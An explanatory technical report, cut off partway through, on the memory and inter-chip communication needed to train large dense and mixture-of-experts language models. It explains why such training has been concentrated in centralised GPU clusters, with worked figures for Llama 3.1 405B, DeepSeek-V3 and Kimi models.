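# Why large dense and mixture-of-experts models have been trained in centralised clusters

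## Dense and mixture-of-experts models, and how their training is divided among chips

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Training such a model takes more arithmetic and memory than one chip can supply, so developers divide the work among thousands of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA or tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. The chips have to exchange data throughout the run, so developers have usually housed them together in a cluster, connected by a very fast internal network. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024) trained its DeepSeek-V3 model this way on 2,048 GPUs in under two months.

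How close together the chips need to be depends on what they send one another and how often, which depends on the model's design. A dense model runs every piece of text through the whole network, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model runs each piece through a small part of the network, with different pieces going through different parts.

### Parameters, tokens and one training step

The *parameters* of a model, or its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are stored in large matrices. *Tokens* are the units of text, each a word or a fragment of one. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has two main blocks. The attention block adds information from other tokens in the passage to a token's vector,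 and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. The intermediate results are called *activations*.

Training runs as a long series of steps, each on one *batch* of text. Recent batches hold roughly 4 to 60 million tokens, according to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from the AI company Hugging Face. One step goes like this:

1. In the *forward pass*, the chips run the batch through the layers from first to last. The model assigns probabilities to the next token at each position, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss.
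2. In the *backward pass*, the chips work from the last layer to the first and compute the *gradient*: for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This calculation reuses the activations, so the chips must either keep them in memory or compute them again.
3. In the *update*, an algorithm, the *optimiser*, uses the gradient to shift every parameter by a small amount that should lower the loss.

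The next batch then starts from the new parameters. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about 60 million tokens per batch, the Playbook's figure for DeepSeek, this would take about 250,000 steps, or one every 19 seconds, and the chips would repeat any per-step exchange each time.

Memory is the first obstacle. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the *optimiser state*. In the common recipe, which mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, every parameter takes up 16 bytes during training:

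| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit copy for the forward and backward passes | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| Weight, 32-bit copy for accurate updates | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

Together, these items make up the model's training state. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, calculated that the training state of a model with 535 billion parameters takes up almost 8 TiB (about 8.6 terabytes). One B200, a recent NVIDIA GPU, has 185 GiB (about 0.2 terabytes) of memory, so the training state alone would fill 44 of them.

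Training also needs memory for activations. For Llama-405B, a dense model from Meta, NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts about 5.6 terabytes of activations in addition to 7.3 terabytes of training state. (The training state works out at 18 bytes per parameter because NVIDIA assumes four-byte gradients.) Engineers can save memory by discarding the activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which requires up to a third more arithmetic. Lower-precision number formats reduce the training state, but by far less than the factor of 40 needed to fit Wojdyla's model on one chip.

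### Dense layers and mixture-of-experts layers

In a dense layer the feed-forward block is, in its simplest form, two matrices with a non-linear function φ between them:

FFN(x) = W₂ φ(W₁ x)

Here x is the token's vector, and the block applies the same W₁ and W₂ to every token. Such blocks hold most of a model's parameters. In Meta's Llama 3-70B, they hold 56 billion of the 70 billion, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*. Designers who want a bigger model without more arithmetic therefore start with these blocks.

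An MoE layer keeps the attention block and replaces the feed-forward block with E separate feed-forward networks, the *experts*, and a small *router* that selects K of them for each token. The general idea dates from the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned it into a layer that engineers could insert in a larger language model and train on a GPU cluster. In one experiment they held the arithmetic per token roughly constant and raised the number of experts. The model with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) 24% lower than that of models with the same computing budget but without a large set of experts.

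The router works in three stages. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix Wᵣ to get one raw score per expert, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(x) = softmax(Wᵣ x), where pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and sᵢ is the raw score of expert i

It then keeps the K experts with the highest pᵢ. Finally the layer adds up the outputs of those experts, each multiplied by its pᵢ:

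MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summing only over the top K experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and a token's raw scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax converts these scores to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs only the first two experts and outputs 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's. The other two experts' parameters still occupy memory, even though this token doesn't use them.

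Routing details vary between models. Shazeer and colleagues selected the top K experts before applying softmax, so the chosen experts' weights add to one (0.73 and 0.27 in the example), and they added random noise to the scores to spread tokens more evenly. DeepSeek-V3 scores each expert separately with a sigmoid, rescales the chosen scores to sum to one, and also has a shared expert that processes every token. These differences affect model quality, but in every case a token's vector has to reach the K experts that the router picked, wherever they are.

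Routers also tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. When experts are on different chips, this leaves some chips waiting for others. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts that receive more tokens get more training, improve faster and are then sent still more. To counter this, they added a term to the loss that penalises uneven use. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score when choosing the top K, and lowers it after any step in which that expert had too many tokens.

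A dense model is the limiting case in which E and K both equal one (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Intelligence*). Any other MoE model needs two numbers to describe its size: *total parameters*, which the chips must store, and *active parameters*, which any one token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Its *sparsity ratio*, total divided by active, is about 18, whereas a dense model's is 1.

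### What a token costs

The arithmetic of training follows a simple rule: about 6 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) per active parameter per token. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, runs as follows. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs in turn. That makes 4 more. For a whole training run,

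C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of FLOPs, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A dense model with the same 671 billion total parameters would need 18 times as many to train on the same text. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside the attention block, which take more computation per token as passages get longer. In a typical large model with vectors of about 8,000 numbers, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else only when passages reach around 64,000 tokens, so the rule is a good approximation for most pre-training.

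A model's memory needs grow with its total parameters, while its computation per token grows with its active parameters. Doubling the size of a dense model doubles the number of chips needed to hold it, but also doubles the computation per token, which keeps those chips busy. Doubling the number of experts in an MoE model while keeping K fixed nearly doubles the memory needed but hardly changes the computation per token. NVIDIA calls this the parameter-compute mismatch. It leaves the chips with less arithmetic to do while they wait for data.

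### Four ways to divide a model

Chips in training mostly communicate through *collective operations*, in which a whole group takes part at once. Two are used constantly. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines an *all-reduce* for sums as an operation in which every chip contributes a list of numbers of the same length and receives the same list of totals. In an *all-to-all*, every chip splits its data into as many pieces as there are chips and sends a different piece to each, without adding anything together.

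A small example shows where these operations come in. Take a model with 8 layers and a group of 8 chips.

**Data parallelism.** Each chip holds all 8 layers and takes an eighth of the batch. The chips run their forward and backward passes independently, producing 8 different gradients. An all-reduce combines these, and every chip then makes the same update. The exchange is large because it covers every parameter, but it happens once per step and can begin while the backward pass is still running. In this plain form, each chip needs room for the full training state. In a sharded form, each chip stores only an eighth of the state, and the chips gather each layer's weights from one another just before using them. Modern training software favours the sharded form, according to *DynaTrain* (2026), a paper on systems for large training runs. Sharding increases traffic by about half and requires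 an exchange at every layer.

**Tensor parallelism.** Each chip holds an eighth of every matrix in all 8 layers. All 8 chips work on the same tokens, and each produces a partial result that can't be used until an all-reduce has added the parts together. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four all-reduces per transformer layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The example model therefore needs 32 across one forward and one backward pass. Overlapping them with computation is difficult, because the next calculation usually depends on the sum.

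In **pipeline parallelism**, chip 1 holds layer 1, chip 2 holds layer 2, and so on. With 8 chips, activations pass from chip to chip 7 times on the way forward, and gradients pass back 7 times. Each transfer is modest and involves only two neighbours. However, chips spend some of their time idle, since chip 8 has nothing to do until the first seven have finished. Engineers reduce this idle time, called the "bubble", by splitting the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the chips. With p chips and m micro-batches, the ratio of idle time to working time is (p − 1)/m in a basic schedule. Each of the 8 chips would therefore be idle for seven times as long as it works with a single micro-batch, but only 22% as long with 32.

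**Expert parallelism** needs an MoE version of the model, say with 8 experts in each layer. Chip 1 holds the first expert of every layer, chip 2 the second, and so on. Each chip also keeps its own copy of the attention blocks and takes an eighth of the batch. Shazeer and colleagues used this arrangement in 2017. At every layer, one all-to-all sends token vectors to the chips that hold their chosen experts, and another returns the results. The forward pass therefore needs 16 all-to-alls, and the backward pass needs 16 more along the same routes.

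Large training runs combine these methods. With 64 chips, engineers might build 8 pipelines of 8 chips each and use data parallelism between the pipelines. Each pipeline is a *replica*, a complete copy of the model. Chips inside a replica exchange data many times per step, while the replicas in this example need to combine their gradients only once per step. Expert parallelism makes replicas less clearly separate, because chips that hold different copies of the attention blocks can divide a single set of experts among themselves.

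### Three meanings of "centralised"

AI training may be called centralised because all the chips belong to one tightly networked cluster, because they share a campus (perhaps in several buildings a short distance apart), or because a few companies own most of the chips. Ownership is separate from physical layout, since a single company could run one training job across data centres in different regions, and a university consortium could own a cluster that fits in one hall. The amount of traffic a model generates affects whether its chips are placed in one cluster or campus, but who owns them depends more on capital and chip supply.

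The network connecting the chips has three tiers. The fastest links join a small group of chips called a *scale-up domain*, typically the 8 in one server or the 72 in one of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. A slower *scale-out network* joins these domains within a site. In Wojdyla's setup, each GPU has one eighteenth as much bandwidth between racks as it has within its own. *Inter-site links*, usually optical fibre, connect separate data centres.

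### The argument in four premises

The technical case for training in one place rests on four premises.

1. *The training state of a large model exceeds the memory of one chip.* At 16 bytes per parameter this is a matter of arithmetic, and for current large models the margin is wide.
2. *Splitting the model makes its chips exchange data many times per step.* The 8-layer example needs 32 all-reduces under tensor parallelism and 32 all-to-alls under expert parallelism for every pass through the model and back. Pipeline parallelism is lighter, with 14 small transfers.
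3. *Only short-range networks can carry that traffic without idling the chips.* This is a claim about measured speeds, and its truth may depend on how engineers split the model. In the benchmarks for *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, going from 8 GPUs in one server to 16 in two typically cut performance by around 43% under tensor parallelism, but by only 14% under pipeline parallelism. The usual yardstick is *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation. *Goodput* is the share of allocated cluster time that goes into useful training steps, so it also registers time lost to breakdowns.
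4. *Replicas must also combine their gradients at every step.* This describes *synchronous training*, in which no replica moves on until all have pooled their gradients. It is the prevailing practice, but it is a choice of algorithm. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues still described the conventional setup as one in which copies of the model worked through their data asynchronously.

If the networks are as restrictive as the argument supposes, the chips of a single replica sit close together because each has limited memory and they exchange data constantly. All the replicas need to share a site only if the gradient exchange between them is also too large or too frequent for the links between sites to complete in the time a training step allows.

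## How large dense and mixture-of-experts models are

The largest language models now have trillions of parameters, but they use only a few percent of them for each token. The table lists published sizes in date order. All compute figures are estimates, calculated as six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Dashes mark models for which the sources give no token count.

| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Sparsity ratio | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated training compute (FLOPs) |
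|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (Databricks) | March 2024 | 132 | 36 | 3.7 | 12 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, dense) | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 1 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025, announced | 2,000 | 288 | 7 | over 30 | over 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
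| Ling 2.6 1T (Ant Group) | April 2026 | 1,000 | 63 | 16 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | over 32 | over 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 2,400 | 95 | 25 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,000 | 52 | 19 | – | – |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, closed) | November 2026 | 2,400 | 71 | 34 | – | – |

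Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 experts per MoE layer, of which the router picks 16 for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called K3 the largest open-weight release when its weights came out in late July. *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists 75 sparse models up to mid-October, none larger than K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is newer than its V4-Pro but much smaller, with 552 billion parameters in its main network.

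Models have also become sparser. In early 2024, DBRX and xAI's Grok-1 (314 billion total parameters, 79 billion active) had sparsity ratios of about 4, based on the counts in Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*. The median model in Raschka's list activates 5.5% of its parameters, a ratio of 18, and the sparsest has a ratio of about 34.

The order is very different when the models are ranked by training compute. Llama 3.1 405B has the second-fewest total parameters in the table, yet among the models with known token counts, only Behemoth took more compute. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, described Behemoth as the largest model whose training details it knew. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, with about a quarter of the compute. DeepSeek used at least 32 trillion tokens.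 If Moonshot trained K3 on 32 trillion as well, which is a guess, the run would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B for a model seven times its size.

### Closed models and the remaining dense ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for their best Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so any figure in circulation is an outside estimate or a rumour. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed but disclosed its total of 2.4 trillion parameters, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The active count in the table is less certain because it comes from a small news site, Radar Digital, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

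Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has also given sizes for its models. By early June 2026 xAI had finished training Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Musk had put the forthcoming Grok 5 at 6 trillion in November 2025, and in April 2026 he described models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters in training, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These figures are hard to reconcile. The Chinese article describes 6 trillion as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies about 3 trillion for each. Tech Times describes 1.5 trillion as three times the size of the production model of June 2026, which implies half a trillion.

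Compute estimates for closed models are just as indirect. Epoch AI described a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs as 100 times larger than Grok 4, the largest run at the time. That implies about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Grok 4, ten times the figure for Behemoth.

No developer is publicly known to be training a new dense model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, although a closed laboratory could be doing so without announcing it. Meta, Mistral and Cohere all built earlier flagship models as dense networks but have since released large MoE models. Dense models remain common at smaller sizes. Alibaba has continued to release them alongside MoE models in its Qwen series, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a family of dense models with up to 32 billion parameters. One plausible reason is that small models often run on a single GPU or a laptop, where memory is scarce,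 and an MoE model's experts take up memory even when they are not being used.

### Why developers moved to mixture-of-experts models

Developers often fix how much compute they will use before they choose a model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a multilingual MoE model whose developers started with about 70 days on 512 B200 GPUs, converted this into a fixed number of FLOPs, and compared designs within that limit.

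A rough calculation shows why such a budget favours MoE. NVIDIA measured about 1,048 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200 systems, which contain B200 chips. At that rate, 512 GPUs would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in 70 days, almost exactly DeepSeek-V3's estimated budget. Dividing by six gives the product of active parameters and training tokens, 5.4 × 10²³, so a model with more active parameters would have to train on fewer tokens.

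A developer with this budget could train a dense model with 405 billion parameters on only 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text that Meta used. A dense model with 37 billion parameters could train on 14.6 trillion tokens, but would have far fewer parameters to store what it learned. An MoE model shaped like DeepSeek-V3 could train on the same number of tokens with 18 times as many parameters as the smaller dense model.

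This is worthwhile only if the additional parameters improve the model. In the clearest measurement at matched compute, Shazeer and colleagues cut perplexity by 24% by adding experts. Their models were small by current standards and predated the transformer, so the size of that gain may not carry over.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, but with looser controls. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge-intensive questions, compared dense and MoE models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The MoE models scored higher than dense models with the same number of active parameters. Such models use the same compute per token, but their training compute is equal only if they were also trained on the same amount of text. Extra storage probably also helps most on a knowledge test. Even there, the returns diminished. The Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion total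 parameters scored 43.0%, against 38.9% for the one with 122 billion, even though the larger model also had 70% more active parameters.

Developers report larger efficiency gains. NVIDIA cites earlier work in which MoE models cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of equal quality. Moonshot reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but K3 also has a new attention design, so the gain can't all be due to its experts.

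An MoE model saves proportionally less time than FLOPs. Wojdyla notes that the time saved also depends on communication, on padding (filling unused slots with blanks so that batches have regular shapes) and on the efficiency of the low-level code. NVIDIA found that large matrix multiplications, the operation at which GPUs are fastest, take up about 70% of execution time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. An MoE layer splits its work into many small multiplications, and sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to the time a layer takes. These losses are considerable, but much of the saving remains. For example, an MoE model that needed a tenth of the FLOPs and used its chips half as efficiently would still need only a fifth of the chip time.

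### How much memory training needs

At 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and Adam's running averages, the training state is a single multiplication. The last column divides it by the 185 GiB of memory on a B200 and rounds up. (A TiB is about 10% larger than a terabyte.)

| Total parameters | Training state | In TiB | B200s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 6.5 TB | 5.9 | 33 |
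| 535 billion (Wojdyla's model) | 8.6 TB | 7.8 | 44 |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 16 TB | 14.6 | 81 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 44.8 TB | 40.7 | 226 |

The architecture makes no difference to this sum, because every expert needs its full training state even when few tokens reach it.

These GPU counts are lower bounds. Wojdyla's team trained on NVL72 racks and planned for 64 working GPUs in each, which together have 11.6 TiB of memory. With sharded data parallelism alone, the largest model the team could fit in a rack had 360 billion parameters, even though its training state took up only 5.2 TiB. The rest of the memory had to hold activations, communication buffers and the weights that each GPU temporarily gathers before computing a layer. About 97% of that model's weights belonged to experts. Expert parallelism avoids gathering those weights, so switching to it let the team enlarge the model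 to 535 billion parameters while keeping about 23 billion active.

At a trillion parameters, the training state in this recipe exceeds the rack's memory even before activations are counted. The EUROPA consortium, a European group that includes the company Domyn, tested a model of about this size on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes the model, which had 952 billion total and 33 billion active parameters. Each replica occupied 384 GPUs with 96 GB of memory each, or about 37 TB in total, more than twice the 15 TB that the 16-byte rule gives. The engineers still moved some saved activations into the memory of the neighbouring processors. They were training on passages of 65,536 tokens, and long passages produce a lot of activations.

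Published memory figures for the same model can differ widely, for several reasons:

- **Number formats.** Storing gradients in four bytes instead of two, as NVIDIA does, accounts for the gap between its 7.3 TB for Llama-405B and the 6.5 TB in the table.
- **Optimiser.** Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which saves four bytes in the usual 32-bit format. DeepSeek used it for V4, and the EUROPA engineers combined it with a variant of Adam.
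- **Activations.** Some tallies include them and others don't. NVIDIA's estimate of 5.6 TB for Llama-405B would nearly double the figure in the table. The amount depends on the batch, the length of the passages and how much the engineers choose to recompute.
- **What counts as a parameter.** DeepSeek gives 671 billion for V3, while NVIDIA uses 685 billion, which includes an auxiliary module that predicts further tokens ahead. Raschka's count for V4.1-Flash leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate memory component.

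Running a model also takes far less memory than training it. Mistral offers a compressed version of its trillion-parameter Large 4 that runs on four B200 GPUs, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Four B200s have about 0.8 TB of memory, which is less than one byte per parameter. Training the model with Adam would take 16 bytes per parameter, and therefore at least 81 B200s.

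### The mismatch between memory and computation

Most of the parameters in Qwen3.8, a large MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen team, are in its experts. According to the dimensions Qwen published, each expert works on vectors of 8,192 numbers and has an inner width of 2,048. Assuming the usual three matrices per expert, that makes about 50 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold about 2.37 trillion parameters, roughly 98% of the model. Each token passes through only 11 experts per layer, which contain 51 billion parameters across all layers. The other 44 billion parameters active for each token are mostly in the attention blocks and other parts that every token uses.

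If Alibaba doubled the number of experts to 1,024 and still sent each token to 11, the total parameter count would rise to about 4.8 trillion, while the active count would stay close to 95 billion. The training state would almost double, from about 39 TB to 77 TB, so training would need more chips to hold it but would give them hardly any additional arithmetic to do.

Dividing computation by memory puts a number on this mismatch. Training takes 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token and 16 bytes per total parameter, so

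FLOPs per token per byte of training state = (6 × active parameters) / (16 × total parameters) = 0.375 / sparsity ratio

The result is 0.375 for a dense model of any size and 0.012 for Kimi K2, which has a ratio of 31. A chip that holds a share of K2 therefore does about a thirtieth as much arithmetic per token as one that holds a share of a dense model. To keep the chips equally busy, engineers have to run about 30 times as many tokens through them, and each additional token adds to the traffic between experts.

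Whether a dense or an MoE model is bigger therefore has no single answer. The next table compares two pairs of models, one with nearly equal total parameters and one with equal active parameters.

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Training state | B200s needed to hold it | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 / 405 | 6.5 TB | 33 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| Llama 4 Maverick (MoE) | 400 / 17 | 6.4 TB | 33 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
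| Olmo 3 32B (dense) | 32 / 32 | 0.5 TB | 3 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Kimi K2 (MoE) | 1,000 / 32 | 16 TB | 81 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |

Meta's two models have almost the same number of parameters and take the same number of GPUs to hold. Measured by training computation, the dense one is much larger, because it needs 24 times as much for each token. Olmo 3 32B and Kimi K2 need the same computation per token, but K2's training state is 31 times larger. Olmo's would fit on three B200s in one server, while K2's would not fit in an NVL72 rack.

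A model's total and active parameter counts both affect what training requires of the network. The total determines how many chips a replica must span and how large a gradient the replicas must combine, which becomes important when they are at different sites. The active count determines how much computing the chips do for each token, and so how much time they have to exchange data while computing.

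## What dense models send between chips

When engineers divide a dense model among more chips, they divide its computation in about the same proportion. NVIDIA says this is why communication usually remains a small overhead for dense models. The size of that overhead depends on how engineers split the model, which determines how much data each chip has to send and whether it can keep computing while sending it.

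The formulas below count the numbers that each chip sends in one training step. Most of these numbers take up 2 bytes. The symbols are:

- h: the model's width, meaning the length of a token's vector
- L: the number of layers
- N: the number of parameters
- T: the number of tokens that one replica processes per step
- t, p and d: the number of ways that tensor, pipeline and data parallelism divide the work, so that the run uses t × p × d chips

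### The cost of an all-reduce

Suppose n chips each hold a list of M numbers, and all of them need the totals. The efficient method has two halves. In the *reduce-scatter*, the chips cut the list into n pieces and pass partial sums around until each chip holds the finished totals for one piece. In the *all-gather*, they pass the finished pieces around until everyone has the whole list. In each half a chip sends (n − 1)/n of the list, so

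numbers sent per chip in an all-reduce = 2M(n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.75M for 8 chips and 1.98M for 128, so a chip in a large group sends only slightly more than a chip in a small one. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that chips passing partial sums to one another can't send less than this, although switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve the amount.

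### Tensor parallelism

A feed-forward block computes W₂ φ(W₁ x). When eight chips share it, each holds an eighth of the rows of W₁ and the matching eighth of the columns of W₂. Every chip starts with the full vector x, computes its own eighth of the inner values, applies φ and multiplies the result by its part of W₂. Since φ acts on each value separately, the chips don't need to exchange any data between the two multiplications. Each chip then has one of the eight terms that make up the output, and an all-reduce adds them. The attention block works in a similar way and needs its own all-reduce, and the backward pass needs one more for each block.

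Each of the four all-reduces per layer covers h numbers for every token. A chip in a pipeline holds L/p layers, so the formula that Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give for one layer and one micro-batch becomes, over a whole step,

tensor parallelism: 8 × T × h × (t − 1)/t × L/p

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chips in Meta's Llama 3 training had to wait for these exchanges in full. Engineers can sometimes hide part of the delay. Narayanan's lecture slides on NVIDIA's dense Nemotron-4 340B list tensor parallelism among the exchanges that can overlap with computation.

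A common refinement, *sequence parallelism*, separates the two halves of each all-reduce. Between the two halves, the chips divide some minor operations by position in the text, instead of every chip repeating them for all tokens. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that this saves activation memory without adding traffic. Besides traffic, they give GPU efficiency as a reason to keep tensor-parallel groups small, because splitting matrices too finely leaves each chip with small multiplications, which GPUs perform less efficiently.

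### Pipeline parallelism

At each boundary between pipeline stages, the chips send h numbers per token in the forward pass and h gradient values per token in the backward pass. If t chips share each stage through tensor parallelism, they all hold the same output, so each can send a different 1/t of it. The receiving server then reassembles the full output over its fast internal links.

The bubble, which is (p − 1)/m of the working time in a basic schedule with m micro-batches, usually costs more than the traffic. *Interleaving* reduces it by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. With 8 layers on 4 chips, for example, chip 1 might hold layers 1 and 5. Work then reaches the last chip sooner, and each micro-batch goes around the pipeline twice. With v groups per chip, the bubble shrinks to (p − 1)/(v × m), while the traffic grows v times:

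pipeline parallelism: 2 × v × T × h / t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this trade usually quite favourable, since the transfers are already small. They also describe a newer schedule that removes the bubble completely. The chips delay computing the weight gradients, which no other stage needs, until they would otherwise be idle. This schedule takes about twice as much memory as interleaving.

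A chip can work on one micro-batch while another is in transit if there are enough micro-batches. Chu and colleagues note that when there are only as many micro-batches as pipeline stages, the chips have to wait for every transfer.

### Data parallelism, plain and fully sharded

Each chip in a replica holds N/(t × p) parameters. Once per step, it combines its gradient with those of the chips holding the same parameters in the other replicas:

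data parallelism: 2 × N/(t × p) × (d − 1)/d

The amount of gradient data the chips exchange depends on the size of the model, not on the number of tokens. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can usually exchange much of the data while they compute the gradients of the earlier layers.

For the fully sharded form, *ZeRO++* (2023) describes the sequence of exchanges. The chips gather the weights before the forward pass, discard them after use, gather them again for the backward pass, and finish with a reduce-scatter of the gradients. Each of these three operations costs as much as half an all-reduce, so the total rises by half, in line with the original analysis in *ZeRO* (2019):

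fully sharded data parallelism: 3 × N/(t × p) × (d − 1)/d

Chips can fetch the weights of the next layer while they compute the current one. Whether this hides the delay depends on how many tokens each chip has to process, because the volume of weights is the same for any number of tokens. Narayanan and colleagues demonstrated this with a 175-billion-parameter model and a fixed batch. On 384 GPUs, full sharding alone reached 144 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, close to the 153 trillion reached by combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. On 1,536 GPUs, each GPU had a quarter as many tokens, and full sharding fell to 44 trillion while the combination still reached 141 trillion. Adding tensor parallelism to full sharding might have narrowed the gap, but they didn't test it.

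Meta considered that pairing for Llama 3 and rejected it. Chu and colleagues explain the choice with a short calculation. Each weight takes 2 bytes to send and is used in 2 FLOPs per token in the forward pass, so a chip with 8,192 tokens does 8,192 FLOPs for each byte it receives. An H100 at its peak rate could do about 19,800 FLOPs in the time its network link takes to deliver a byte, so it would spend much of its time waiting. At the average rate Meta achieved, the figure would be about 8,000, and the gathering might just have kept up. Meta instead chose a partly sharded form, which divides the optimiser state and gradients but doesn't gather the weights a second time. Its traffic is the same as that of plain data parallelism.

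### Llama 3.1 405B, worked through

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384 (the match with the number of GPUs is a coincidence). The main configuration used tensor parallelism of 8, pipeline parallelism of 16 and data parallelism of 128, so there were 128 replicas, each occupying 128 GPUs in 16 servers. Each training step covered 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens (16.8 million tokens in total), so each replica processed 16 passages, or 131,072 tokens.

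The GPUs averaged 400 trillion FLOPs per second, 41% of their peak. By the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, one step took about

(6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million) / (16,384 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds

For tensor parallelism, the formula gives 8 × 131,072 × 16,384 × 7/8 × 126/16, or about 118 billion numbers per chip. At 2 bytes each, that is 237 GB per step.

**Pipeline parallelism.** Meta interleaved the pipeline with one layer per group, so each chip held about 8 groups. If each chip sent only its eighth of every vector, it sent 2 × 8 × 131,072 × 16,384 / 8, or 4.3 billion numbers (8.6 GB).

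**Data parallelism.** Each chip held 1/128 of the model's 405 billion parameters, or about 3.2 billion. Meta exchanged gradients as 4-byte numbers for stability, so the gradients for each chip's share came to 12.6 GB. Distributing the updated weights as 2-byte numbers added 6.3 GB.

| Exchange | Sent per chip per step | Average rate per chip | Where it travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 237 GB | 38 GB/s | Inside one eight-GPU server |
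| Pipeline parallelism | 8.6 GB | 1.4 GB/s | Between servers |
| Data parallelism | 18.8 GB | 3.0 GB/s | Between replicas |

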